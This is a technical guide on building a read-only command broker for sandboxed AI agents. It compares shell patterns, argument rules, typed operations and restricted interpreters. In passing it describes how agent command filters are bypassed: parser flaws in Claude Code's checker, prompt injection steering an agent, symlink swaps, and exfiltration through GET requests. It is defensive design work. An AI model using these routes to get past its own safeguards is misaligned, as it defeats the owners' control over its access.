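| `awk` (process text) | No form that is easy to check | The program text can write files, run commands and use the network. | Replace: the agent runs it in its sandbox |
| `git branch` | `--show-current`, or `--list` with fixed options | A bare name creates a branch. Other options move, rename, copy or delete one. | Restrict to these forms |
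| `journalctl` (system log) | A limited number of entries for one service, without a pager | Options delete old entries, follow new ones or open other log files. | Restrict |
| `ping` (test a connection) | A few packets to an address on a fixed list | Without a count it runs until stopped. A flood option sends packets as fast as it can. | Replace with a reachability test |
| HTTP GET, usually through `curl` | One request to a fixed address, with the response returned | Options save the response to a file, send data or change the method. A redirect leads to another address. | Replace with a fetch of named pages |

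`find` could also go under "restrict", since its tests on names and dates are harmless. The case for replacing it is that a search operation with four parameters is easier to check than a command with dozens of tests and actions.

#### Git branch in detail

Suppose an agent is investigating a failed deployment and wants to know whether the server has a branch called `release-7`. A natural guess is `git branch release-7`, but this command creates the branch if it doesn't exist and prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent may well take the lack of output to mean that the branch already existed, and a later check would seem to confirm this because the branch is now there.

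`git branch` followed by only a word creates a branch with that name, so a whitelist entry that accepts a pattern for listing branches has to supply `--list` itself. This is easy to miss because the synopsis in Arch Linux's *git-branch* manual page shows `--list` as optional in the form that lists branches matching a pattern.

In current versions of Git, `-l` is short for `--list`, but an older edition of the documentation lists it among the options for creating a branch. Running `git branch -l` followed by a word can therefore list branches on a server with a current version of Git but create one on a server with an older version. A whitelist entry should use `--list` and record the Git versions the reviewer checked.

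Even a fixed form depends on the repository it runs in, because a repository's settings can name a program for Git to start during a read. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of 30 design decisions, sets four conditions for treating a Git status or log command as read-only:

- No option points Git at another folder or configuration.
- The command line does not also change directory.
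- It does not first create Git's own storage files.
- Neither the folder nor its parents contain the files of a bare repository (one without a working copy) or a link to storage that nobody has verified.

The conditions serve a broader rule that a command may run without approval only if the checker parses it exactly as the shell will. Joshi found that the harness behind the catalogue, Joshi's own, did not follow this rule. A broker can meet the conditions more easily than a general coding tool because its owner can choose the repository in advance. The section on preventing a read-only call from gaining more authority covers settings files that the agent can write.

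### Disputed cases

The six questions show what a command can do, but people still disagree about which effects a read-only policy should forbid.

#### Filling a local cache

The agent-callable filter divides side effects into three classes. It blocks commands that change an outside service, such as `git push`, or make lasting changes to a tool's settings, such as `gcloud config set`. It allows commands that fill a local cache or download a copy, such as `git fetch`, which brings in new history from another machine, and `docker pull`, which downloads a packaged program. Evaneos allows them because they are useful in an investigation.

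This trade-off is sensible on a developer's laptop, where a download is easy to delete and the filter is only meant to reduce the number of prompts. Evaneos says its filter offers no security guarantee. A broker on a server has good reasons to be stricter. If the disk is already full, a 2 GB download makes the failure worse. `git fetch` contacts another machine, often with a login stored on the host, and updates the host's record of where the remote branches point. If a deployment script reads that record, the fetch changes what the script will do. The agent can avoid these problems by making its own copy of the repository in its sandbox.

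Other caches are harder to avoid. `dnf`, the package manager on Red Hat systems, may download a fresh package index before listing available updates, although an option makes it use its existing copy. A workable rule is to permit a cache write if only the broker's own commands read the cache, the cache has a size limit, and filling it needs neither the network nor a login from the host.

#### Reads that make a server work

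Terraform manages cloud infrastructure, and its `plan` command reports what a deployment would change without making the changes. The default settings of agent-callable allow `plan`, although it fails at least two of the six questions. To produce the report, Terraform starts plug-in programs and logs in to the cloud provider. By default, it also locks the shared record of the infrastructure while it runs, so a colleague's urgent deployment can fail or have to wait.

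A command with a short reply can still make the server do a lot of work. A web page that shows a single monthly total may make a database read millions of rows each time somebody opens it, and an agent rechecking the answer may open it ten times. If the agent needs the figure regularly, the server can compute it on a schedule and the broker can return the latest copy. The copy will be slightly out of date, which rarely matters for a monthly total but would matter for the free space on a failing disk.

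#### Reads with no natural end

According to Debian's copy of the manual, `journalctl --follow` prints recent entries and then each new one as it arrives. `tail` has a similar option, and on Linux `ping` runs until someone stops it. At any given moment, these commands behave like ordinary reads. But each one occupies a process for as long as it runs, and a harness that waits for the command to finish can't return any output to the model.

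Following a log suits a person watching a screen. An agent can get the same lines in finite replies by asking for the entries since its last request. The broker's time limit would eventually stop a command that follows a log, but it is better to leave the follow option out of the permitted form and keep the time limit for commands that unexpectedly run too long.

### Three other meanings of "read-only"

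Designers often take the label "read-only" from something they already use, such as web requests, agent tools or databases. The label carries a different guarantee in each.

#### Safe methods in HTTP

Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard that defines what the methods mean, calls a method *safe* if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe in this sense. The server may still make changes, such as writing a log entry or charging an advertiser, but the client isn't responsible for them.

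A safe method is therefore a convention about what a request means, which the server's programmer has to follow, and some don't. Links that cancel a subscription or confirm an email address often take effect as soon as anything opens them, so an agent that follows every link in a mailbox to see where it leads could do both.

A proxy can restrict which HTTP methods a program uses. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me restrict a specific agent binary to read-only* (2026), its OpenShell software can limit a specific program to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. A proxy decrypts each request, checks its method and path, and denies methods such as POST and DELETE. This guarantees which methods reach the server, but not what the server does with them. It also blocks some reads, because many services accept complicated searches only through POST.

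A request that uses a safe method such as GET can still leak stolen data, because the address can contain the data and NVIDIA's example allows any path on the chosen site. Fan and colleagues label their harness's web-fetching tool "read-only", although its own description lists an outbound request as a side effect. The label suits their purpose, which is to mark tools that don't change the agent's workspace and can run at the same time as others. Somebody who copied it into a broker's whitelist would be using it for a different purpose, because it doesn't indicate whether a tool can send data out.

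#### The read-only hint in MCP

A tool offered through the Model Context Protocol can include a `readOnlyHint` field, which its author sets to true to claim that the tool does not modify its environment. If the field is missing, the client should assume that the tool may modify it. The protocol does not check the claim, and under the specification, clients should not rely on such hints from servers they don't trust. The claim may be false because the author is malicious or because they made a mistake, such as not knowing that `git branch` creates a branch when given a name.

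In the other direction, a broker's developer who has classified each operation can use the hint to tell the harness which calls need no confirmation. But the hint applies to the whole tool and can't vary with the arguments, so it would be inaccurate on a single tool that runs any Git command but accurate on one that only lists branches.

MCP has a separate field, `openWorldHint`, for tools that deal with outside systems. A read-only web search can still send stolen data out, so a harness that skips confirmation for every read-only tool should check both fields.

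#### Read-only transactions

A database transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and many databases let a client declare a transaction read-only. The database then enforces the declaration itself, unlike an HTTP server or an MCP client. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, rejects statements that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, or that create, alter or drop tables. It applies the same check to `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which looks like a request for information but runs the statement it explains in order to time it.

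The guarantee covers little beyond the database's contents. A read-only transaction can still write to temporary tables. With enough privileges, it can call a function that disconnects another user, or copy a query's results into a file on the server. It can also do harm by staying open, because PostgreSQL keeps old versions of changed rows for as long as an open transaction might read them. On a busy database, a forgotten read-only transaction can slowly fill the disk.

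The declaration also lasts only as long as the transaction. If the broker passes on text containing several statements, one of them can end the read-only transaction, and any that follow run with the account's normal rights. The broker should accept one statement at a time and log in with an account that has permission only to read the tables the agent needs, so that the account cannot change any table even after the read-only transaction ends.

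## Choosing the form in which the agent asks

A whitelist entry such as "`git branch` with `--list`" protects the host only if the broker can reliably tell whether a request matches it. How hard this is depends on whether the agent sends a line of text for a shell, an argument vector, a named operation with a few values, or a script for an interpreter that carries out every command itself.

Suppose the agent needs to find log files over 1 GB. The table shows this request in each form and what parses it after the broker approves it. If a later program parses the request differently from the broker, the host runs something the broker did not approve.

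| Form | The request | What parses it after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command line | `find /var/log -type f -size +1G`, as one string | A shell, then `find` |
| Argument vector | The same six words, as separate items | `find` |
| Typed operation | `large_files(place="logs", min_bytes=1000000000)` | `find`, but the broker wrote the command |
| Interpreter | The same line as in the first row | Nothing, because the program that checks the line also carries it out |

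### A shell command line checked against patterns

In the first form, the agent writes a command as a person would type it, and the broker compares the text with patterns before passing it to a shell. Claude Code works this way. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that an asterisk in a pattern stands for any run of characters, including spaces, so `find /var/log *` matches the sample request. By that rule alone, it would also match a search that deletes whatever it finds. Anthropic handles the worst cases separately, so a general rule for `find` does not cover commands that use `-exec` or `-delete`. A broker built the same way would need an exception for each of the nine dangerous actions described in the previous section, and its developer would have to study every other program on the list as closely.

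Patterns are also easy to get slightly wrong. In Claude Code, `ls *` allows `ls` with any arguments, but `ls*`, without the space, also allows `lsof`, a different program. The pattern `git * main` matches both a command that shows the history of the main branch and one that pushes changes to it.

Before applying a pattern, the checker has to determine how many commands the line contains. Claude Code recognizes seven separators, including the line break, and requires each command between them to match a rule. It also strips a few prefixes such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit, so a rule for `find` still matches `timeout 30 find /var/log`. It does not strip `devbox run`, which also runs its arguments as a command, so the pattern `devbox run *` allows any program. A broker's developer would have to identify every program on the host that runs its arguments as a command.

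Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub addresses, which fails to match harmless variations such as an extra space or `https` instead of `http`. Anthropic's first suggestion is to block `curl` in the shell and give the model a separate web-fetching tool that checks the site's domain, which amounts to replacing the pattern with a typed operation.

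Letting the agent ask in shell commands is attractive because a simple version takes very little code and the agent can ask for almost anything. Models are trained on a great deal of shell code, and a single line can find the large files, sort them by size and print the end of each one. Most of the work comes later, when the developer discovers how much of the shell's language the checker has to parse.

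### Why the checker and the shell disagree

A shell transforms a command line before running it. Bash replaces variables with their values, runs any command substitutions and inserts their output, splits the results into words, expands wildcards into file names and removes quotation marks. A checker that examines the original text has to predict the outcome of all these steps.

The prediction can fail even without an attacker. Suppose the agent wants to search only names ending in `.log` but forgets the quotation marks and writes `find /var/log -name *.log -size +1G`. If `test.log` is the only file ending in `.log` in the shell's current directory, the shell replaces `*.log` with that name. `find` then looks only for large files called `test.log` and prints nothing, so the agent concludes that no log is over 1 GB.

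To predict which filenames the shell will substitute for an unquoted wildcard, the checker would have to read the current directory. An attacker who can create files there may be able to choose a name that the program treats as an option. Claude Code therefore asks the user about any unquoted wildcard in a command such as `find` or `sort`, whose options can write files or run programs.

Claude Code's own checker had a flaw, CVE-2025-66032, in versions before 1.0.93. According to the official record, CVE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), errors in parsing shell commands let an attacker get past the read-only check and run arbitrary code. The errors involved short options and `IFS`, a shell variable that holds the characters at which the shell splits text into words. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed untrusted content in the model's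 context, as with the flaw described earlier, CVE-2025-55284.

The two flaws need different repairs. CVE-2025-55284 came from a list that was too broad, so a narrower list could fix it. A narrower list might not have helped with CVE-2025-66032, because the check could parse a command as harmless and approve it even though the command did something else when it ran. The record for CVE-2025-66032 also lists a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas the earlier flaw affected only confidentiality. CISA noted that a proof of concept existed but judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

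A survey by the security company Adversa AI found that attackers could bypass the command filters of 10 out of 11 popular tools (reported in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026).

A checker should refuse any line it cannot parse. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* requires this. The draft describes how a component of GitHub's Copilot software extracts command names from a shell request so that a permission check can compare them with a list. If the parser finds no name, the request can go ahead only if its entire text matches a rule exactly.

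This default covers only the failures that the parser detects, so it doesn't help when the parser returns a wrong answer without an error. GitHub's draft also forbids treating the parser's output as proof that a command is safe. For example, sending a command's output to a file doesn't change the extracted name, so the parser returns `sort` whether the command prints its result or overwrites a file with it.

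### An argument vector checked by rules

If the agent sends the command as separate items and the broker starts the program without a shell, as in AG2's restricted mode, the program receives the same items the broker checked. But some Windows programs expand wildcards themselves, so AG2 also expands them during the check and refuses the command if the result includes a forbidden file.

The program still parses its own arguments, and programs do this differently. In `grep -e -v`, for example, `-v` is the text to search for, because `-e` takes the next argument as its value. Without `-e` before it, `-v` is an option that makes `grep` print the lines that don't match. A checker needs to know, for each program, which options take a value and whether several single-letter options can share a hyphen. This is far less work than parsing a shell's language, and the developer can do it one program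 at a time.

The agent loses pipes, loops and variables. It can still run one command, read the output and process it in its own sandbox, although this may take several requests instead of one.

#### Codex's prefix rules

Codex uses rule files to control which commands may run outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the format, which is still experimental. Each rule lists the items that a command's argument vector must begin with, and each item is either one word or a set of alternatives. The rule's decision is to allow the command, ask the user or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. A rule that omits the decision allows the command, which is a surprising default for a security setting.

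OpenAI (2026) has published two of the rules it uses internally:

- The first allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show and list pull requests (proposed changes to a project on GitHub).
- The second allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which report on software running under Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines.

All five commands run outside the sandbox without approval. The sample rule in the documentation requires the user's approval for each `gh pr view`, so OpenAI's own examples differ on whether that command needs it.

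Prefix rules suit `gh` and `kubectl` because the subcommand comes near the beginning and largely determines whether the command writes anything. The rules don't restrict what comes after the subcommand. `kubectl get` can return Secrets, the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, if the account has permission to read them. `kubectl logs` has an option to follow a log indefinitely. A broker's owner should be concerned about both, even if an engineer typing the same commands might not be.

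The same method doesn't work for `find`, whose actions can come anywhere after the directory. Even a rule containing all six items of the sample request would match if the agent added `-delete` at the end, because the rule only specifies how the command begins. To be safe, the broker would have to require the rule to match the whole command, but the owner would then need a separate rule for every combination of directory and size.

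An option in an unexpected position can also prevent a match. In OpenAI's example, the rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` because `--repo` comes before `view`. This is only a small inconvenience if the rule was meant to allow the command, but a rule meant to forbid it fails to block it. A designer should therefore avoid allowing a broad group of commands and then forbidding a few of them by prefix.

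Agents often ask to run `bash` with a whole script as its last argument, which can hide several commands in a single item. Codex splits the script if it contains only plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or a pipe, and then checks each command separately. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats it as a single call to `bash`, which a rule for `find` does not match. Agents are likely to run into this often. People commonly add `2>/dev/null` to a `find` command to hide errors about directories they can't read, and that one redirection prevents the split. (Codex can also intercept programs as a script launches them, as the section on building the broker explains.)

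Two features of the format are worth copying. A rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. A rule can also include a reason, which Codex may show when it rejects a command. OpenAI recommends using the reason to suggest an alternative. An agent that receives only "denied" may waste many calls on variations of the same request.

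A broker that runs unattended has nobody to ask, so it needs a fixed answer for rules that require a person's approval. Google's *Policy engine* describes a similar feature in the coding agent Gemini CLI, which treats such rules as refusals when the agent runs without a user.

#### Google's command_filter

In *agent-shell-tools*, `command_filter` controls commands on the host. The project carries Google's name but, according to its README, is not an officially supported Google product. A rule file describes the patterns a command's arguments may follow and marks each path as readable or writable. For the sample request, a rule could accept one readable path, `-type f`, and `-size` with a value, so a request that added `-delete` would not match.

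The marks apply only to paths that appear in the command. They don't limit which other files the program opens, which helpers it starts or what it does with the user's logins. The safest approach is to write a rule for each operation instead of each program. For example, permission to fetch the logs of an automated GitHub job grants much less than permission to use `gh`. A designer who writes rules this narrow has already done most of the work of defining typed operations, and trusts the agent only to write the command correctly.

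### A typed operation

With a typed operation, the agent doesn't write a command at all. When the broker receives `large_files(place="logs", min_bytes=1000000000)`, it can handle the request as follows:

1. It looks up `large_files` and refuses any name it doesn't find.
2. It checks that the request contains exactly two values, `place` and `min_bytes`.
3. It looks up `logs` in a table of permitted places and gets `/var/log`.
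4. It converts `min_bytes` to a whole number and checks that the number lies within a set range, such as one million to one trillion.
5. It builds the argument vector `find /var/log -xdev -type f -size +1000000000c` and starts `find` without a shell.

The broker passes none of the agent's text to `find`. It takes the path from its own table and writes the digits from a number it has already converted. An extra option hidden in either value would fail at step 3 or step 4.

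The developer writes the command only once, so the details are worth getting right. The option `-xdev` keeps the search from crossing into another filesystem, such as a network disk attached below `/var/log`. The letter `c` makes `find` count in bytes. In GNU `find`, `+1G` means more than 1,073,741,824 bytes, so the command the agent would have written misses a log of 1.05 GB.

#### Values that have to be free text

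Some values can't come from a table. An operation that searches a log for an error message has to accept whatever text the agent is looking for. If that text starts with a hyphen, the search program may treat it as an option.

The usual protection is the argument separator, `--`. Many programs treat everything after it as data, so the broker puts its own options first, then `--`, then the agent's value. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) recommends this for every value that comes from outside, and its example also includes an option that makes the search program treat the text literally instead of as a pattern. The separator also makes the operation more accurate, since an agent may have a good reason to search a log for `-1`, which the program could otherwise read as an option.

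The `--` separator doesn't work everywhere. `find` treats the first argument after its directories that starts with a hyphen as the beginning of the search conditions, and `--` doesn't reliably change that. The broker can avoid this by passing only absolute paths, which start with a slash. Many programs also read from standard input instead of a file when given a single hyphen, even after the separator. The developer still has to check each value's length, characters and meaning, and confirm that the installed program supports `--`.

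Trail of Bits, a security company that audits agents, considers a handler for each tool, which checks the input and builds the command, significantly better than a list of safe commands but less safe than a sandbox.

#### What typed operations cost

Each operation needs its own code, description and tests, and the agent can request only the information that the developer anticipated. To let it find out which large logs have grown since yesterday, somebody has to add a parameter. Red Hat's MCP server takes this approach with a fixed set of tools (see the section on how narrow the whitelist should be).

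If a general operation such as `run_find(arguments)` were used to save this work, the broker would still need rules for the arguments, because the operation takes an argument vector.

A typed operation can also mislead the model, even though the operation specifies exactly what the broker runs. For example, `large_files` would not list the deleted log in the full-disk example, because `find` reports only files that still have names. An agent that relied on the operation's name might conclude that the logs were not the problem, so the description should include a note that the results omit deleted files.

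The broker can return the results as separate fields for path, size and date. This matters because a Linux file name can contain a line break, so one file with a carefully chosen name can look like two in plain text output.

### An interpreter that implements the commands

In the fourth form, the agent writes shell code again, but the host's own shell doesn't run it. Datadog's rshell, an open-source restricted shell written in Go, is the most fully documented example.

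rshell parses the sample line, looks up `find` among its own commands and calls a function written in Go. It doesn't start a shell or run the host's `find` program. The check and the execution use the same parsed version of the line, so there is no second parser that could interpret it differently. Unlike the other three forms, this one doesn't depend on which version of `find` the server has.

#### What rshell refuses by default

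According to Datadog's *rshell* (2026), the project's README, every kind of access is off until somebody turns it on:

- *Commands.* With no configuration, every command fails with exit code 127, which shells normally use for "command not found". The owner adds commands individually, under names such as `rshell:find`.
- *Programs on the host.* rshell cannot start them unless the developer who embeds it supplies code to do so. Adding that code would bring back the problems of the second form.
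- *Files.* Commands that open files can reach only the directories on the owner's list.
- *Environment variables.* The environment starts empty.
- *Output to a file.* The only permitted destination is `/dev/null`, which discards what it receives. The common `2>/dev/null` therefore works, but any other file causes an error.

The directory list has a few exceptions. `df`, `ss` (which lists network connections) and `ip route` read fixed locations where the operating system reports its own state, whichever directories the owner has listed. An owner who doesn't want an agent to see the server's network connections has to leave `ss` off the whitelist.

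#### Commands without their dangerous options

Datadog blocks individual options in its versions of the commands. Its `sort` cannot write to a file, its `sed` (which edits text) cannot change a file in place, and its `find` cannot delete anything. Its `awk` cannot run other programs or write files, so it is reasonable to offer here even though the previous section advised against whitelisting the ordinary version. Its `ss` cannot close connections or show which process owns them.

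`find` keeps its `-exec` action, which runs a command on each file it finds. On an ordinary system, this would let the agent start any program the account can run. rshell passes the command back to its own interpreter, which applies the same whitelist, so `-exec` can only run commands the agent could have requested directly. `xargs`, which builds commands from its input, works the same way.

The agent can still do a lot in a single request. rshell supports pipes, `if` statements, `for` loops and command substitution, with output limited to 1 MiB per substitution. For example, an agent could find the logs over 1 GB and print the last 20 lines of each. rshell does not support arithmetic in shell syntax, and it lacks some familiar options, such as searching for file names by regular expression.

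Models learn shell commands mostly from examples written for standard programs, so they will sometimes use features that rshell lacks. In the best case, the agent gets an error and tries something else. The agent is less likely to notice the problem when a command accepts the same option but handles it slightly differently. rshell includes a `help` command that lists what it supports, and a harness could show that list to the model at the start of a session.

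#### The price of rewriting everything

An interpreter takes by far the most work to build of the four forms. The README of May 2026 lists 33 commands, some as small as `true`, which does nothing and reports success. It omits `awk`, `lsof` and `jq` (which processes structured data), although Datadog's current documentation includes all three. With the May version, the agent in the full-disk example could have calculated that 30 GB was missing, but it could not have found the deleted log until somebody wrote `lsof` in Go.

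Reimplementing commands also introduces new bugs. rshell's `find` has had only months of use, compared with decades for GNU's. A bug in it could expose a file or use up the server's memory, and a crash may bring down the larger program that the interpreter runs inside. Operating system limits are also harder to apply, because restricting an embedded interpreter restricts the whole program around it. A broker that starts `find` as a separate process can remove network access from that process alone.

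Most teams would adopt an existing interpreter instead of writing one. They should check which commands it includes, because an interpreter that implements its own commands is not necessarily read-only. The shell from Strands Agents also implements dozens of commands without starting other programs, but one of them is `curl`. The shell's owner declares which files, internal addresses and credentials it can reach. That suits an agent doing development work, but a diagnostic broker would need a much shorter list.

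### Matching the form to the job

Typed operations are usually the best starting point for a broker that serves a sandboxed agent. The agent can process text in its own sandbox, so it needs the broker only for facts about the host. A diagnosis such as the full-disk example uses only three or four kinds of fact.

An interpreter makes more sense when the developer can't predict the questions, or when the data is too large to send to the sandbox. Both are true for Datadog, because its customers run all kinds of software and a single log may be several gigabytes. Rules for argument vectors are a reasonable compromise for programs like `kubectl`, whose subcommands separate reading from writing fairly cleanly and whose output would take a long time to reproduce in typed operations.

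Matching shell commands against patterns is hard to justify in a broker. Claude Code uses such patterns mainly to reduce the number of permission prompts, whereas a broker would rely on them as its security boundary.

A broker can offer more than one form, but the agent, or an attacker steering it, can use whichever allows the most. If the owner adds `large_files` but keeps an old rule for `find`, the new operation adds no protection.

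## Building the broker on the host

A broker with typed operations can be a small program, but an attacker who controls the sandbox can send it anything. Suppose the agent that is diagnosing the full disk wants the last 200 lines of the web server's access log. The owner's policy for that server could look like this, in plain pseudo-code:

```
places:
  var      = /var
  web_logs = /var/log/nginx

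limits:
  each operation: 10 seconds, 64 KB of output
  each caller:    2 operations at once, 30 requests a minute

disk_free()
  run /usr/bin/df --local --block-size=1
      --output=target,size,used,avail

dir_sizes(place: var or web_logs)
  limit: 40 seconds
  run /usr/bin/du --one-file-system --null --block-size=1
      --max-depth=1 <path of place>

deleted_files()
  return the contents of /run/broker-reports/deleted-files

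read_log(file: name, lines: whole number from 1 to 500)
  open <file> inside web_logs
  run /usr/bin/tail --lines=<lines>, with the open file as its input

service_status(service: nginx or app)
  run /usr/bin/systemctl show <service>.service
      --property=ActiveState,ActiveEnterTimestamp
```

A *name* here is 1 to 64 letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, and can't start with a dot or a hyphen. The file name is the only text from the agent that the broker uses unchanged, and it never appears on a command line. The `--null` option makes `du` end each entry with a zero byte, which no file name can contain, so a directory with a line break in its name can't look like two directories.

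`deleted_files` returns a saved list instead of running a program, because the broker's ordinary account can't see which files other accounts' processes have open. A scheduled job with administrator rights runs `lsof` once a minute, removes the names that the policy hides and saves the result in `/run`. That directory is normally in memory, so the job can still write there when the disk is full. The list can be a minute out of date, which hardly matters for a 30 GB file, and the broker never needs administrator rights.

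### Identifying the caller

The broker listens on a Unix socket in a directory that only the agent's account can enter. The directory's permissions matter because some older Unix systems ignore permissions on the socket file itself. A network port on the same machine would be less secure, because a local process running under any account can usually connect to it.

On Linux, the broker can query the kernel (the core of the operating system) for the account that opened the connection. The caller can't forge the result, so the agent needs no password. The kernel also supplies a process number, but the broker shouldn't rely on it, because the process may have exited and another process may now have the same number.

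Several containers may run under the same host account, so the account alone may not identify which one sent a request. A simple remedy is to create a separate socket for each sandbox and make it visible only inside that sandbox. The broker can then identify the sandbox by the socket that received the request.

An agent on another machine can't open the socket, so it needs an encrypted connection and a token, a secret string that the harness attaches to each request. The token should expire when the session ends, and the harness should keep it out of the prompt, because an injected instruction could get the model to reveal it. Both methods identify the sandbox but not the program inside it, so the broker can't distinguish the agent from a malicious package.

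Permission to change the policy should come through a separate channel from the agent's requests. Brightwave, a company whose research agents run in cloud containers, built a broker that lets them work on a user's own computer. Brightwave's *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* explains that the broker receives and checks the agent's requests on one channel and receives the user's decisions, such as choosing a folder in a system dialog, on another. The agent can't reach the second channel, so a hijacked agent can't approve its own request.

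Brightwave's broker can also write files and run shell commands, so its users need a way to grant permissions as they work. A read-only broker on a server doesn't need one. Its policy can be a file that only an administrator can edit and that no request over the socket can change.

### Checking the message

Requests and replies could have these fields:

```
request:
  id          text, up to 36 characters
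  operation   one of the five names
  parameters  exactly those the operation lists

reply:
  id          copied from the request
  status      ok, refused or failed
  output      up to 64 KB
  errors      the program's error messages, up to 4 KB
  truncated   yes or no
  message     the reason for a refusal or failure
```

The broker reads at most 4 KB per request and waits only a few seconds for the rest of an incomplete one. Without these limits, a caller could use up the broker's memory or hold connections open indefinitely.

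The broker then parses the message once and uses the parsed values in every later step. The format can still be ambiguous. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, two fields can have the same name, and some parsers keep the first while others keep the last. If one part of the broker checked the first value and another used the last, the broker could act on a value it had never checked. It should refuse duplicate fields, unknown fields and values of the wrong type.

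Next, the broker looks up the operation in the policy and checks that this caller may use it. It repeats the check for every request, even if the same caller made an identical one a second ago.

A check on the policy itself can catch the owner's mistakes. Brightwave excludes home directories, system directories and credential stores from every grant, regardless of what the user selects. A server's broker could similarly refuse to start if its policy lets `read_log` open files in `/etc`.

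### Opening a file safely

The obvious check for `read_log`, that the full path starts with `/var/log/nginx/`, can be bypassed by a *symbolic link*, a file that redirects to another path. For example, `old.log` in that directory could lead to a private key. A more careful developer would follow any links first and then check where the path ends up.

This still leaves a gap between the check and the opening of the file. An attacker who has taken over a program that can write to the log directory, such as a web application, can leave an ordinary file there for the check and replace it with a link before the broker opens it. The gap may last less than a millisecond, but the attacker can keep swapping the files while a hijacked agent keeps requesting the log. The attack is worthwhile if the broker's account can read files that the compromised program can't, which is likely for an account that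 reads several services' logs.

The broker can close the gap by having the kernel check the path as it opens the file. At startup, the broker opens `/var/log/nginx` and keeps its *file descriptor*, the number a process uses to refer to something it has open. For each request, it uses the Linux system call `openat2` to open the file name relative to that descriptor. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag makes the call fail if any part of the path leads outside the directory. The kernel applies this rule while following the path, so an attacker can't use a swap beforehand to lead the broker outside the directory.

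The choice of flags matters:

- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` still follows a relative link that stays inside the directory, such as one from `current.log` to today's file. It rejects all absolute links, including those that lead back into the directory.
- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects every symbolic link. This is stricter, but it can cause errors on servers that use links for ordinary purposes.
- `O_NOFOLLOW`, an older flag, rejects a link only in the last part of the path, so it doesn't notice if an attacker has replaced a directory with a link.
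- `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` rejects special links under `/proc` that lead straight to something a process has open, possibly outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks these too, but the manual recommends setting both flags because that may change.

For the sample policy, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` are enough. The `openat2` call that takes these flags needs Linux 5.6 or later, and FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent. FreeBSD's first version of the flag had a bug that made it insecure, which is a good reason to use an existing implementation. Datadog uses Go's standard library type `os.Root`, which also opens paths relative to a directory.

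After opening the file, the broker checks with the kernel that it is a regular file and refuses anything else. It should open the file in non-blocking mode, because opening a named pipe can otherwise wait forever. It should also refuse a file that has more than one name. A *hard link* gives an existing file a second name, and `openat2` does not reject one in the log directory, even if the file's other name is in a private directory.

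The broker then gives `tail` the open file as its standard input. If it passed the path instead, `tail` would open the path again and the gap would return.

### Starting the program

The policy gives the full path of every program because a bare name is ambiguous. OpenAI pointed out in the documentation for an earlier Codex tool that `ls` may not run `/bin/ls`. Another program called `ls` may come first in `PATH`, or the shell may have an alias or function with that name. Using the full path avoids the `PATH` search, and starting the program without a shell avoids aliases and functions. Only an administrator should be able to replace the program at that path.

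A program that constructs its own commands can still mishandle the arguments. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex parsed arguments for Git commands. The flaw let an attacker run code on the user's computer if the user opened a malicious folder. OpenAI has fixed it in an update. The typed operations in the sample policy make this kind of mistake less likely.

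The broker controls several other things when it starts a program:

- *The account.* The program runs under an ordinary account that can read what the policy requires but can't change the policy or the broker.
- *The environment.* It contains only a fixed `PATH` and `LC_ALL=C`, which keeps messages and number formats the same whatever the server's language.
- *The input.* Unless the broker supplies an open file, the program's input is empty, and it has no terminal. The policy includes no interactive programs, but if one unexpectedly asks a question, it reaches the end of its input instead of waiting for an answer.
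- *Open descriptors.* The program inherits only its input, output and error channels. If it also inherited the broker's socket or log file, it could write to them. Bolin and colleagues (2026), in *Commit Graph*, a log of changes to Codex, describe a similar precaution for the socket that Codex uses to approve commands.

### Limits on time, output and rate

The broker has to read the program's output and error messages at the same time. If it read all the output first, a program with many errors could fill the error channel and block, and the broker and the program would wait for each other forever.

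When a program reaches a limit, the broker stops it and any programs it has started. On Linux, the broker can do this reliably by starting each operation in its own control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. But a process waiting for a dead network disk may still not stop. The broker should report a failure without waiting for the process to end, and keep counting it as one of the caller's two operations. Otherwise, an agent that retries could fill the server with stuck processes.

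The time limits also have to fit the harness. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex waits 60 seconds by default for a tool on an MCP server. If the broker let `du` run for 90 seconds, Codex would time out while `du` was still reading the disk, and the model might well start another search. The sample policy's 40-second limit leaves time for a reply. The broker immediately refuses a third simultaneous request, because time spent in a queue would count toward the 60 seconds.

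The rate limit should count refused requests, because an attacker looking for a weakness will probably cause many refusals. If the broker cuts off the output at 64 KB, it sets `truncated` to "yes", because an agent that doesn't know a list is incomplete may conclude that a file missing from it doesn't exist.

### Replies and refusals

The table shows how the broker would handle seven requests under the sample policy.

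| Request | Result | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| `read_log(file="access.log", lines=200)` | Accepted | The last 200 lines of the log |
| `dir_sizes(place="var")` | Accepted | The size of each directory, with an error for any that the account can't read |
| `read_log(file="../auth.log", lines=200)` | Refused by the schema check | "file must be a plain file name, without slashes." |
| `read_log(file="old.log", lines=50)`, where `old.log` links to a private key | Refused on opening | "web_logs has no readable file called old.log." |
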